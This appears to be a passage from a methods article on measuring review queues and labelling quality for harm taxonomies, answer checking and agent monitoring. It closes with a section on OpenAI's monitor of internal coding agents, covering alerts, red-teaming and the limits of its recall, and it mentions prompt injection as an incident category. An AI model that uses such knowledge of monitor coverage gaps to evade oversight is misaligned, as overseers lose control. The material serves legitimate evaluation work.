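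The control group's labels matched 40% of GPT-4's suggestions. When people saw the suggestions, their labels matched 81% to 87% of them, depending on the display. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 on the control group's labels and 0.79 on labels from people who saw its suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster.

One label, for people who based their vaccination decision on data, went from 4 uses to 19. The suggestions may have reminded people of a label that applied, or persuaded them to accept one that didn't. The experiment shows how strongly suggestions influence labels, but it cannot distinguish these explanations or show which set of labels is better, because the control group's labels were probably incomplete too.

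The form of the suggestion matters as well. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts under the correct legal category. One group saw a single highlighted category with a reason, and another saw arguments for and against several categories:

| Advice | Correct with one highlighted category | Correct with arguments for several |
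|---|---|---|
| Right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The difference when the advice was right could be due to chance. Taking the figures at face value, the single suggestion produces more correct reports only if it is right more than about 86% of the time, and the video system is right only 35% to 40% of the time. Decisions took longer with the arguments, a median of 236 seconds instead of 204. Wrong advice did the most damage when it named a closely related category, and a taxonomy with hundreds of policies has many such categories.

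AI suggestions may influence crowdworkers and ordinary users more than professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, and three other studies that did the same found much weaker evidence of bias. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* describes a 13-week randomised trial in which ten certified specialists assigned diagnosis codes from a very large list. AI suggestions made them faster without reducing their accuracy. Google's raters resemble these specialists more than they resemble crowdworkers, so the crowdworker results probably overstate how much AI suggestions would bias Google's raters.

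### A blind control sample

A platform can measure how suggestions affect its raters by hiding them for a random sample of videos, while still generating and storing them. Comparing these videos with those reviewed with visible suggestions shows how many suggested violations raters would have found unaided, and whether they find more violations elsewhere without suggestions directing their attention. The sample also gives a recall estimate that the suggestions have not inflated.

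Blind raters still forget policies, so a team could divide the list among several raters to find violations of policies that the system never suggests. With 300 policies and 20 per rater, each video would need 15 raters, so this is affordable only for a small sample.

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a small blind check of an automatic flag for one behaviour in records of AI agents' work. Two annotators judged 60 events without seeing the automatic labels. Measured against one annotator's judgements, the flag had a precision of 87% (20 of 23 events) and an estimated recall of only 50%. But eight of the ten events it seemed to miss fell outside the written definition, and excluding them raised the estimate to 83%. The two annotators agreed on whether the behaviour had occurred in only 24 of 42 events. When a definition is this hard to apply, a larger sample would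 narrow the margin of error but would not settle which events the flag should have caught.

*WhoSaidIt* used a design that needs no separate control group. Annotators recorded their own judgement before seeing the model's labels, so each item could have both a blind label and a revised one. The design takes more time per item, and annotators who know that suggestions are coming may put less effort into their first judgement.

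## Language-model outputs sorted into large harm taxonomies

People who sort language-model outputs into a long list of harms forget some of the categories, just as video raters forget policies. Their labels form a grid with a row for each output and a column for each category, and most of the cells are empty. Public datasets differ in whether an empty cell means that somebody checked for the harm and didn't find it or that nobody checked.

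### What an empty cell means

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) published *BeaverTails*, a dataset of questions with answers from a language model. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described OpenAI's moderation classifier in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* and released a test set of 1,680 texts. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) trained small safety classifiers on a three-level taxonomy.

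| | BeaverTails | OpenAI's test set | Opir's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 14 | 8 | 996 (16, 126 and 854 on the three levels) |
| Who labelled | More than 70 crowdworkers, with a quality-control team | Annotators, with audits by OpenAI staff | Mostly language models |
| Empty cell | Checked if the answer is labelled safe, otherwise uncertain | Unknown | Unchecked |
| Metrics reported | Agreement and accuracy | Area under the precision-recall curve for each category | Micro, macro and weighted F1, and category accuracy |

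BeaverTails annotators could label a question-answer pair safe only after confirming that it posed no risk in any of the 14 categories. One harmful category was enough to make a pair unsafe, so an annotator who marked violence but missed a privacy violation would still get the overall label right. Checking the overall labels would not reveal the omission.

The larger BeaverTails set has an average of 3.34 annotations per pair, compared with one in the smaller set, so some omissions show up as disagreements between annotators. In the larger set, annotators agreed on safe or unsafe 81.68% of the time. About 55% of the labels were "unsafe", so annotators would agree about 51% of the time by chance, and Cohen's κ is roughly 0.63. With 55% of labels unsafe, a random ranking would have a P@k of about 0.55.

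OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* states that a missing category means the label is unknown. In Hugging Face's *openai moderation api evaluation*, a copy of the data, 12 of the first 49 rows have missing labels. Eleven lack labels for sexual content, hate and the severe subcategory of each, and one of these is a text about sex as a form of self-harm. The twelfth is a piece of fiction in which a character describes a plan to destroy a city. It has labels only for sexual content and sexual content involving minors, so the data doesn't show whether it counts as violent.

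A violence detector that ranked this text first would be marked wrong if a script replaced the missing label with a zero. This mistake is easy to make. Stepanov and Smechov's evaluation uses a standard function that turns each item's list of labels into ones and zeros, and an unknown category becomes a zero unless an earlier step removes it. Bachar and colleagues instead score each pair of text and category separately, so it is simple to drop the unknown pairs and keep the text's other labels. The test set is still in use, and OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports results on it from 2024 evaluations of a later moderation model.

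For Opir, a language model wrote 30 unsafe prompts for each label. A panel of three models then judged whether each prompt was really unsafe, but this check does not show which of the other 995 labels also apply.

Stepanov and Smechov list review prioritisation among Opir's uses, but the metrics in the table do not measure it well. F1 depends on a score threshold, which is 0.5 by default in their tests. A classifier that scored every violent output 0.4 and every other output 0.1 would have an F1 of zero for violence but a perfect P@k.

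### Precision that varies by category

An overall precision figure can hide categories in which most labels are wrong. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared experts' ranking of security risks with 6,639 public incident reports. Three language models sorted each incident into one of 20 categories or marked it as out of scope. The team checked 323 of the labels by hand. To measure recall, a reviewer judged each of 1,200 incidents from its text alone, then made a final decision after seeing the models' votes.

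Precision was 93% for prompt injection (text that overrides a system's instructions) but 13% for attacks on the numerical representations some systems use to store text. If precision among the top 20 incidents in each category were the same as in the whole category, reviewers would find about 19 real cases of prompt injection and two or three of the other attack.

Many errors involve closely related categories. Precision was 31% for exposure of a system's hidden instructions, which the models often confused with prompt injection. Attackers may expose those instructions to write a better injection, so many incidents belong in both categories. Because each incident gets only one category, these incidents are always missing one true label.

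Some of the estimates rest on very little data. The 33% precision estimate for one category comes from a single checked label, which was evidently wrong. The statistical model initially treats every precision from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and one error moves the average from 1/2 to 1/3. The 90% interval runs from 3% to 78%.

Lambros and Wilson use a Bayesian model to correct the number of incidents in each category. Its basic logic is:

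Corrected count = labelled count × precision / recall

Suppose the models put 80 incidents in a category with a precision of 0.13, so about 10 really belong there. The corrected count is 21 if recall is 0.50 and 208 if recall is 0.05. Low precision always lowers the corrected count, which exceeds the original count only when recall is lower than precision. The paper is inconsistent about this. It says that misfiled incidents make the true count lower, but also that low-precision categories get large upward corrections because so much of their count is noise.

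The correction is especially unreliable for the 342 incidents from a database of AI harms and controversies. The team had no precision checks for these, so it assumed an average precision of 50%. For 16 of the 20 categories, it also assumed a recall of about 1%. At those values, each labelled incident counts as about 50, so the result depends more on the assumptions than on the data. For three categories whose recall could not be established from the data, the final ranking uses only the experts' votes, which seems safer.

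### Labels that nobody proposed

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, or 59 labels in all. Two researchers then checked 60 posts, to which the model had assigned 129 labels, and found a precision of 89.2%.

This check cannot measure how many labels the model missed. The model assigned the 60 posts an average of 2.15 labels each, of which about 1.92 were correct. Recall would be 0.96 if the posts had two true labels each on average, 0.64 if they had three, and 0.48 if they had four. The model was told to assign a label only when it was at least 70% certain, which favours precision over recall.

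The check also provides little evidence about individual categories, because it covers only about two assigned labels for each of the 59 categories. Precision in the full dataset may differ from 89.2%, because the researchers made sure that every label appeared in their sample, whereas 45% of posts in the full dataset have the label for user frustration.

The study did measure recall at an earlier step, when the model selected the 575,000 posts from 5.7 million. Two researchers checked 50 selected and 50 rejected posts and reported a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. These figures imply that 35 of the selected posts and one of the rejected posts were about AI harms. But the model rejected roughly nine times as many posts as it selected. If one in 50 of the roughly 5.1 million rejected posts was about AI harms, the model missed about 100,000 such posts and found about 400,000, so recall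 was closer to 0.80. With only one miss in the sample, recall could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99.

OpenAI's auditors check labels for omissions as well as errors. For each category, they read 10 texts that annotators marked as harmful and 10 that the classifier gave a probability above 50%. Markov and colleagues use the second group to estimate recall. When harms are rare, this requires reading far fewer texts than random sampling, but it finds only omissions that the classifier scored above 50%.

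For a taxonomy the size of the Reddit one, people can check for missing labels directly. Asking about all 59 labels for 60 posts would take 3,540 questions. Asking first about the 12 main categories would take 720, and reviewers would then ask about subcategories only where the answer is yes. With two main categories per post and about four subcategories in each, that would add about 480.

### When an annotator and a classifier disagree

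The European Union requires online platforms to report each moderation decision to a public database under one of 17 broad categories. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) used GPT-4.1 to match the written rules of 31 online services to these categories. To test the results, one of the researchers labelled 75 passages without seeing GPT-4.1's labels.

Leaving out three catch-all categories, precision was 0.298 and recall 0.425. These figures imply that the classifier assigned 57 labels and the annotator 40, with 17 in common. The classifier may have been wrong about the 40 labels that only it assigned, or the annotator may have overlooked some of them. If all of the annotator's own labels are right, the possibilities are:

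| Share of the classifier's 40 extra labels that are true | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Half | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Ranucci and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate classifier error, annotator error and unclear categories. They therefore treat the classifier's results as suggestive and rely more on the wording of the categories. Having two more people answer a direct question about each of the 63 disputed labels would help. If both say that a passage concerns scams, the annotator probably overlooked it. If they disagree, the category may be unclear.

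The classifier's accuracy of 94.0% is no comfort, because assigning no labels at all would have scored 96.2%.

### Averages over common and rare harms

Suppose one day's outputs include 400 cases of a common harm, 40 of a less common one and 2 of a rare one, and reviewers read the top 20 outputs for each. Even with perfect detectors, P@20 is at most 1.0 for the first two harms and 0.10 for the rare one, so the macro average is at most 0.70.

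The micro average has the same ceiling, since reviewers can find at most 42 harmful outputs in 60 readings. In fact, macro and micro P@k are always equal when every category has the same budget:

Macro P@k = (1/C) × Σ (hits in category c / k) = (total hits) / (C × k) = micro P@k

C is the number of categories. The two averages differ only when budgets differ.

A single pooled queue of 60 outputs can score 1.0 by listing 60 cases of the common harm, in which case reviewers never see the rarest one. This is good if the only aim is to find as many harmful outputs as possible, but bad if the rarest harm is much more serious.

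Observed rates can also produce low ceilings. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, Markov and colleagues found sexual content in 1.49% of texts, hate in 0.17%, self-harm in 0.09% and threatening hate in 0.03%. In 10,000 texts, that would be about 149, 17, 9 and 3 cases, so the ceilings on P@20 would be 1.0, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.15. The macro ceiling over all eight of OpenAI's categories is about 0.81. These rates are uncertain because they appear to come from about 6,000 texts, in which 0.03% would be about two cases.

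Dividing each category's P@k by its ceiling would make the scores easier to compare, but the ceiling depends on the true number of cases. If annotators recorded only one of the two rare cases, the ceiling would seem to be 0.05, and a detector that found both would score 2.0. It is safer to report the number of reviews and confirmed cases for each category alongside any average.

### Dividing a budget among categories

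The best way to divide 60 reviews depends on how serious each harm is and how well its detector works. Suppose a team considers a case of the less common harm 5 times as serious as a case of the common one, and the rare harm 100 times as serious. The detector for the common harm is right 90% of the time, and the one for the less common harm 60% of the time. The two rare cases could be anywhere in the top 40 of the rare harm's queue, so each review there has a 5% chance of finding one.

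| How the team divides the budget | Reviews (common, less common, rare) | Expected cases found | P@60 over all reviews | Severity points found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 20, 20, 20 | 18, 12, 1 | 0.52 | 178 |
| By number of cases | 54, 6, 0 | 48.6, 3.6, 0 | 0.87 | 67 |
| By number of cases × severity | 30, 15, 15 | 27, 9, 0.75 | 0.61 | 147 |
| By expected severity per reading | 0, 20, 40 | 0, 12, 2 | 0.23 | 260 |

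The proportional budget has the highest precision but finds the smallest amount of serious harm. It also depends on case counts that may be wrong. If annotators recorded no cases of the rare harm, that harm gets no reviews, so its recorded count stays at zero.

Weighting the case counts by severity helps, but here it still does worse than an equal split. The value of the next reading depends on the chance that it finds a case, multiplied by the severity of that case, and not on the number of cases in the queue. This product is 0.9 for the common harm, 3 for the less common one and 5 for the rare one, so the team should start with the rare harm and read until it has probably found both cases.

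This last approach is very sensitive to the severity weights, which are rough judgements. If the rare harm were 50 times as serious as the common one instead of 100 times, its product would fall to 2.5, and all 60 reviews would go to the less common harm. A sensible compromise is to give every category a few reviews and divide the rest by expected severity. These minimum reviews also keep the estimate of each detector's precision up to date.

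When there are hundreds of categories, even a small minimum number of reviews per category is too many. A team that reads 50 outputs a day would need almost three weeks to review one output for each of Opir's 996 labels. The team could instead review the top three outputs for each of the 16 top-level categories, or 48 in total. If the team treats these as samples of each detector's usual output, the standard error could be as high as 0.29 for a single category but at most about 0.07 for the macro average. The team could then estimate its detectors' average performance each day, but would need weeks of data to compare individual detectors.

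The same output may appear in several queues. If 10 of the 60 places are repeats, reviewers need to read only 50 outputs, and the team can use the other 10 readings elsewhere. Each queue's P@k should still count only outputs in its own category as hits. A threat found in the privacy queue is worth recording, but it should not count as a hit for the privacy detector.

### Ranking categories for one output

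When a system suggests categories for each output, P@3 has a different ceiling. Suppose outputs have 1.2 true labels on average and none has more than three. A perfect system would put all of an output's true labels in its three suggestions, giving an average of 1.2 hits:

Highest possible P@3 = 1.2 / 3 = 0.40

A P@3 of 0.36 is therefore close to the maximum of 0.40 in this case. If some outputs had more than three labels and the average were still 1.2 labels per output, the maximum would be lower, because three suggestions could not cover all the labels on those outputs.

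The highest possible P@3 is far lower if the test includes ordinary harmless outputs. The rates that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic add up to about 0.033 labels per text, which would limit P@3 to about 0.011. A team should therefore measure P@3 only on harmful outputs, and separately measure how often the system suggests harms for harmless ones.

Missing labels affect the maximum possible P@3 as well as a system's measured score. If the average of 1.2 recorded labels per output is only half the true number, and no output has more than three true labels, a perfect system would have a true P@3 of 0.80 but score 0.40 on the recorded labels. If some outputs had more than three true labels, it could score below 0.40, because unrecorded true labels could fill some of its top three places.

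### Credit for a parent or sibling category

In a tree of categories, some mistakes are closer to the truth than others. Opir's taxonomy has a mid-level category for indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads), with separate labels below it for emails, calendars, web pages and other sources. Suppose the true label is the one for emails, and a system suggests the one for calendars. There are several ways to score this:

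- **Exact match:** the system gets no credit.
- **Match at a higher level:** the system gets full credit, because both labels have the same parent.
- **Share of the path:** the system gets two thirds, because the top-level and mid-level categories are right and only the lowest label is wrong.

Averaged path scores are hard to interpret. An average of 0.67 could mean that the system always picks a sibling of the true label, or that it is exactly right two thirds of the time and completely wrong otherwise. Reporting exact P@k separately for each level avoids this problem.

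Whether to give credit for a sibling category depends on how the team uses the label. If the same reviewer handles both kinds of injection, confusing them matters little. But in OpenAI's taxonomy, sexual content involving minors is a subcategory of sexual content, and giving credit for the parent category would hide a failure to recognise the most serious cases.

A script can also use the tree to add missing parent labels, as described in the section on tagging. The Reddit data needs this step because Rowe and colleagues had their model consider a main category only when none of its subcategories fitted. A script can't infer missing subcategory labels from a main category label. A post labelled with a main category may also belong in one of its subcategories, but finding out requires checking the post directly.

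Adding parent labels can inflate P@k when a system ranks all levels of the taxonomy in one list. In the study of platform rules, the classifier labelled 19 passages as cyber violence against women, and 18 of those also got the broader label of cyber violence. If both labels are correct and appear in the top three, P@3 counts one finding as two of the three possible hits. Removing the parents of any label already on the list prevents this.

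A catch-all category has a similar effect. The EU list includes "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which made up 21.4% of the classifier's assignments. Ranucci and colleagues point out that every breach of a platform's specific rules also breaches its terms. A system could therefore score a hit on every breach by suggesting this category, so the category should not count towards P@k.

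### Disagreement and omission

If asked about a missing category, an annotator who forgot it would agree that it applies, while one who disagrees would still say no. These cases look the same in a dataset that stores only positive labels, but they need different treatment.

Suppose three annotators label an output, and each has the same independent chance of marking a certain category:

| Chance that one annotator marks it | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
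|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least two of three mark it | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Chance that at least one of three marks it | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

If a category applies but annotators tend to forget it, a majority vote makes omissions more likely whenever each annotator's chance of marking it is below 0.5. Asking the other annotators about any category that one person marked would be better. But if 30% of people consider the output harmful and 70% have thought about it and disagree, a majority vote correctly reports the more common view, and accepting any single mark would produce many disputed labels.

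People disagree about harm even when they are asked about it directly. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts were mostly borderline cases, and ratings varied most for those written to be moderately to fairly harmful. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, but personal characteristics alone explained only about 2% of the variation, compared with 27% for features of the prompts.

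The Reddit study also shows disagreement more than omission. The two researchers were shown the same assigned labels, so neither could have forgotten one, yet they agreed on whether all, some or none were right for only 71.7% of posts.

Disagreement between models is harder to interpret. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used three safety models to judge requests and responses about images, and combined their verdicts into five levels from safe to unsafe. When people compared pairs from different levels, they chose the item from the less safe level as riskier 71% of the time and the other item 11% of the time, with ties in the rest. The levels are therefore informative. But one of the three models processes only text. If it labels a request safe because the danger is in the image, its verdict is closer to a missing judgement than to a disagreement.

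For disputed outputs, P@k can use the share of reviewers who consider each output harmful. If 60% of reviewers would call each of the top 50 harmful, the average share is 0.60, while a majority vote gives a P@50 of 1.00. Both figures are correct, but only the average share shows that the cases are disputed. Propensity correction would be a mistake here because dividing by 0.60 would also give 1.00, treating every "not harmful" judgment as a missed harmful label.

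A team that already records which categories people checked can also store the number of yes and no votes for each, to distinguish disputed categories from unchecked ones. A disputed category might have three yes votes and two no votes, while an unchecked one has none.

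## Review queues for language-model answers and agent transcripts

Factual errors are easier to label than harms, because people rarely disagree about whether an answer gives the wrong revenue figure. Researchers can also plant the errors themselves, so no label is missing. Several studies from 2026 test review queues on complete or nearly complete labels, so it is possible to work out afterwards how missing labels would have changed the results.

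### Wrong answers left unread

*Risk Is Not Review Value* tests queues on 720 answers built from two public datasets, one about financial reports and one about scientific claims. Half the answers are correct, and the other half contain a planted error, such as a changed number. The simulated review covers 20% of the answers, or 144. The first measure is the Wrong-Answer Exposure Ratio:

Share left unread = (wrong answers outside the top k) / (all wrong answers) = 1 − recall at k

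Lower is better, but 144 readings cannot cover 360 wrong answers, so the share left unread cannot fall below 1 − 144/360 = 0.600.

A queue ordered by the estimated risk of error left 0.605 of the errors unread, with a 95% interval of 0.604 to 0.607. The study's own queue, which also considers how easily each error can be repaired, left 0.600 unread. A random order leaves 0.800 unread and has a P@144 of 0.50. P@144 was 0.99 for the risk queue, whose top 144 included about two correct answers on average, and 1.00 for the repair queue, so both queues ranked errors well even though their unread shares look poor.

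When half the answers are wrong, the test is too easy at this review budget to distinguish between two good queues. The researchers reduced the share of wrong answers to 20%, at which point a perfect queue could have caught them all. The risk queue left 28.0% of the wrong answers unread, and the repair queue left 21.2%.

### Errors left after repair

The second measure gives credit for a wrong answer only if it is in the top k and the evidence supplies a definite correction:

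Exposure after repair = 1 − (repairable wrong answers in the top k) / (all wrong answers)

A changed number can be repaired because the right figure is in the source table, but a claim that exaggerates the scope of a finding can't be, because it has no single correct wording in the source.

The repair queue starts from the same risk score as the risk queue. It multiplies that score by one weight for ease of repair and another for severity. In one of the study's 32 runs, its top 144 contained these errors:

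| Planted error | Total | Repairable | Repair weight × severity weight | In the top 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 60 | 60 | 1.00 × 1 = 1.00 | 56 |
| Reversed direction | 60 | 60 | 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 | 30 |
| Unsupported addition | 60 | 32 | 0.42 × 2 = 0.84 | 13 |
| Wrong conclusion | 120 | 0 | 0.20 × 3 = 0.60 | 45 |
| Distorted scope | 60 | 0 | 0.09 × 2 = 0.18 | 0 |

Averaged over all runs, exposure after repair was 0.881 for the risk queue (0.877 to 0.885) and 0.716 for the repair queue (0.713 to 0.719). The risk queue therefore reached about 43 repairable errors, and the repair queue about 102. The intervals are narrow because they reflect only differences between runs on the same 120 source facts. Resampling the facts gives a difference in exposure between the queues of 0.165, with an interval of 0.160 to 0.168.

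P@k does not reflect this difference. The study also tested a queue that uses the true error labels to select the wrong answers and sorts them by severity alone. Its P@144 is perfect, but its exposure after repair is 0.977, so it reaches only about eight repairable errors, compared with about 32 for random reading.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions. They based both the repair weights and the rules for what counts as repairable on the same five types of error, so the repair queue has a built-in advantage. The repair weight is the product of two ratings, one for how explicit the correction is and one for how clear the necessary action is. Adding 0.2 to both ratings, capped at 1, raises the combined weight of a wrong conclusion from 0.60 to 1.26, above that of a changed number. The queue then fills with errors that receive no repair credit, and its exposure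 after repair rises to 0.888, slightly worse than the risk queue's.

The rule that wrong conclusions are never repairable is also doubtful, because 73% of the repairs to wrong conclusions succeeded in a pilot with 100 answers. When errors are weighted by severity, the repair queue leaves more unread than the risk queue (0.668 versus 0.549), so a team that mainly wants to catch serious errors could reasonably prefer the risk queue.

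Repairs can also make correct answers wrong, which this measure ignores. Gulati and Wunder had models re-solve school mathematics problems five times and take the most common answer. Across 1,308 problems, this corrected 120 of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers but made 28 correct ones wrong. For Gemma 3 12B, it corrected 19 and made 7 wrong. Human reviewers may introduce fewer errors, but a team that measures exposure after repair should subtract the ones they do introduce.

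### The same queues with missing labels

Now suppose that annotators had labelled the 720 answers and had recorded every repairable error but only half of the others. This is plausible, since a wrong number is easier to notice than an exaggerated claim. The runs have about 160 repairable errors on average and 200 others, so the labels would include 260 of the 360 errors. The propensity formulas from the first section then give these expected values:

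| | Risk queue | Repair queue |
|---|---|---|
| Repairable errors in the top 144 | 43 | 102 |
| Other errors in the top 144 | 99 | 42 |
| Mean propensity of these errors | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| True P@144 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Observed P@144 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| True share left unread | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| Observed share left unread | 0.644 | 0.527 |
| True exposure after repair | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| Observed exposure after repair | 0.835 | 0.608 |

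The two queues are almost equally good at finding errors, but they look far apart when measured with the incomplete labels. The repair queue cannot do any better, but with these labels it appears to have room for improvement, because the lowest possible share left unread seems to be 1 − 144/260 = 0.446.

Missing labels make exposure after repair too low for both queues because they remove only unrepairable errors from the denominator. Rereading each queue's top 144 would correct P@144 but not the other two measures, which need the total of 360.

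### Errors caught at small budgets

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested queues on errors that models made naturally. Three open models each answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, which financial analysts wrote about company filings. A script compared each answer with the reference answer and allowed a difference of 2%. The study then ranked the answers in several ways, including by the model's own judgement, meaning the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct. Another ranking used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and has learned from answers already graded. The table shows the share of all errors each ranking caught. The last column gives the probe's approximate P@k, which is recall times the share of wrong answers, divided by the budget:

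| Model (share of answers wrong) | Budget | Caught by own judgement | Caught by probe | P@k, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (30%) | 10% | 22% | 27% | 0.81 |
| | 20% | 37% | 45% | 0.68 |
| | 30% | 50% | 58% | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (40%) | 10% | 21% | 22% | 0.88 |
| | 20% | 36% | 38% | 0.76 |
| | 30% | 48% | 51% | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B (32%) | 10% | 18% | 26% | 0.83 |
| | 20% | 32% | 44% | 0.70 |
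| | 30% | 44% | 58% | 0.62 |

At a 20% budget, the probe leads by 7.5 percentage points for Qwen (3.4 to 11.6) and 12.0 for Gemma (7.6 to 16.6). For Llama, the probe does no better than a classifier that combines the model's own judgement with the probabilities of the words in its answer. Because Llama makes more errors, its queue has the lowest recall of the three but the highest P@k. Recall at a fixed percentage is therefore a poor way to compare queues for different models.

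Overall recall can also hide a failure to catch confident errors, which matter most because people are less likely to question them. Wang calls an answer confident if the model gave the same answer in all eight repeat attempts. With a budget to review 20% of the answers, ranking by Llama's own judgement caught only 7% of its confident errors, much worse than the 20% expected from reading answers at random. Ranking by the probe caught 26%.

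To save computing time, Wang ran the repeat attempts for every wrong answer but for only 1,500 correct answers per model. In this sample, 1,137 of Qwen's 2,503 confident answers (45%) are wrong. Weighting each correct answer by the inverse of its sampling rate lowers this to about 23%. Without the weights, P@k would be far too high.

The labels contain some mistakes. Wang estimates that 4–6% are wrong, about equally in both directions. If the script misgrades 5% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, then:

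Observed P@k = 0.95 × true P@k + 0.05 × (1 − true P@k)

An observed P@k of 0.68 then corresponds to a true value of 0.70, and observed differences between queues are a tenth smaller than the true ones. This does little harm unless misgrading is more common among the answers that one queue ranks highly.

Gulati and Wunder made a similar comparison with mathematics problems and a budget of 5%. They used GSM8K and MATH, a second set on which the models made more mistakes. Each model judged its own answers, and the probe read the model's internal activity during that judgement. The P@k columns follow from the published recall and error rates:

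| Model and dataset | Highest possible recall | Recall, own judgement | Recall, probe | P@k, own judgement | P@k, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.263 | 0.487 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.308 | 0.402 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.28 | 0.120 | 0.227 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.27 | 0.200 | 0.254 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.19 | 0.157 | 0.170 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
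| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.101 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The probe's lowest recall was 0.101, in a queue where nearly every answer reviewed was wrong. Like the 0.600 floor, this figure means little unless compared with the best possible value.

The probe led in all six rows, and every 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The error rate among unread answers fell by between 0.38 percentage points (0.13 to 0.64, for Qwen on MATH) and 2.01 points (1.21 to 2.66, for Llama on GSM8K). But at a 20% budget, the probe no longer had a clear lead on GSM8K for Gemma or Qwen, so a team should compare detectors at the budget it will have. It should also test them on its own data, because probes in both studies did worse when trained on one dataset and used on another.

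Gulati and Wunder excluded answers that reached the length limit before finishing, including 534 of Llama's 5,000 answers on the MATH test. This is reasonable for their comparison, but a real queue would contain such answers. A 5% review budget covers 250 answers, so unfinished ones could fill it completely. If unfinished answers count as errors, P@250 would then be 1.00, but reviewers would find only errors that a simple script could have detected.

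The definition of an error can also determine which queue looks better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a scoring rule to predict which of two model responses people preferred. The paper's queue selected 2,222 of 26,710 predictions (8.3%) and caught 263 of the 487 cases where the rule picked the wrong response. Rankings trained to predict errors were not clearly better or worse at that review budget. When predictions on pairs that people called a tie also counted as errors, the total rose to about 2,000, and the trained rankings did better than the paper's queue at every budget tested.

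### Ties at the cut-off

A fixed-budget queue uses only the order of the scores, but rounding can still affect it by giving the same score to outputs that previously had different scores. An extreme case is reducing a model's judgement to "yes" or "no", which lowered the AUROC for Qwen on GSM8K from 0.873 to 0.582.

When a group of tied outputs straddles the cut-off, the scores don't determine which of them people read. Gulati and Wunder average over all the ways of filling the remaining places at random. For P@k, this gives:

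Expected P@k = (positives above the tie + places left × share of the tied group that is positive) / k

Suppose 44 outputs score above the tie and 36 of them are harmful. That leaves six places in the top 50 for 12 tied outputs, of which 4 are harmful. The expected P@50 is (36 + 6 × 4/12)/50 = 0.76, but the actual value could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.80, depending on which six of the tied outputs reviewers read. If a script keeps tied outputs in file order and the file lists harmful outputs first, the script will report 0.80 every time.

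The formula requires labels for all 12 tied outputs. A team that labels only the outputs it reads should choose six of the 12 at random, so that its P@50 is right on average.

Ties were common in Gulati and Wunder's data but had little effect at the 5% budget. Gemma's 1,319 judgements on GSM8K had only 144 different values, and the largest tied group in any of the six tests had 173 answers. However, the tie at the 5% cut-off never involved more than two answers, compared with up to 56 at the other budgets they tested. Ties are a bigger problem for tools that sort outputs into a few categories, such as the legal review tool described earlier.

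### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

Agent transcripts have no reference answers. OpenAI runs an automatic monitor on the work of its internal coding agents, and in March 2026 it published figures for the monitor's first five months. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor had covered tens of millions of trajectories, or records of what an agent did. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert and went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. No real conversation triggered the highest-severity alert.

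A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. The daily number varies because the monitor sends reviewers everything above a set severity level, not a fixed number of cases. The equivalent of P@k is the share of alerts that reviewers confirm. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke misbehaviour, so this share should be calculated separately for red-team cases and ordinary work. Red-team cases are more useful for estimating recall because staff know which cases they created.

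A team that could read 50 transcripts a day would have time for about 43 more, and could read the highest-scored transcripts that did not trigger an alert. If many of those showed misbehaviour, the alert level would be too high.

The absence of alerts at the highest level could mean that the most serious misbehaviour never happened or that the monitor does not detect it. Without known cases, the only way to measure recall for such misbehaviour is to stage examples.

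### Recall relative to what staff notice

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others that nobody had reported. This is a measure of recall, but only relative to the cases that staff noticed:

Recall relative to staff reports = (reported cases that the monitor flagged) / (all reported cases)

Here it equals 1.00, and how much that proves depends on the number of reports, m. If the monitor's true recall for such cases is r, and the cases are independent, the chance that it catches all m is rᵐ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of r at which this chance is 5%:

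Lower bound = 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 1 − 3/m

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is good once m is about 10 or more:

| Reports, all caught (m) | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
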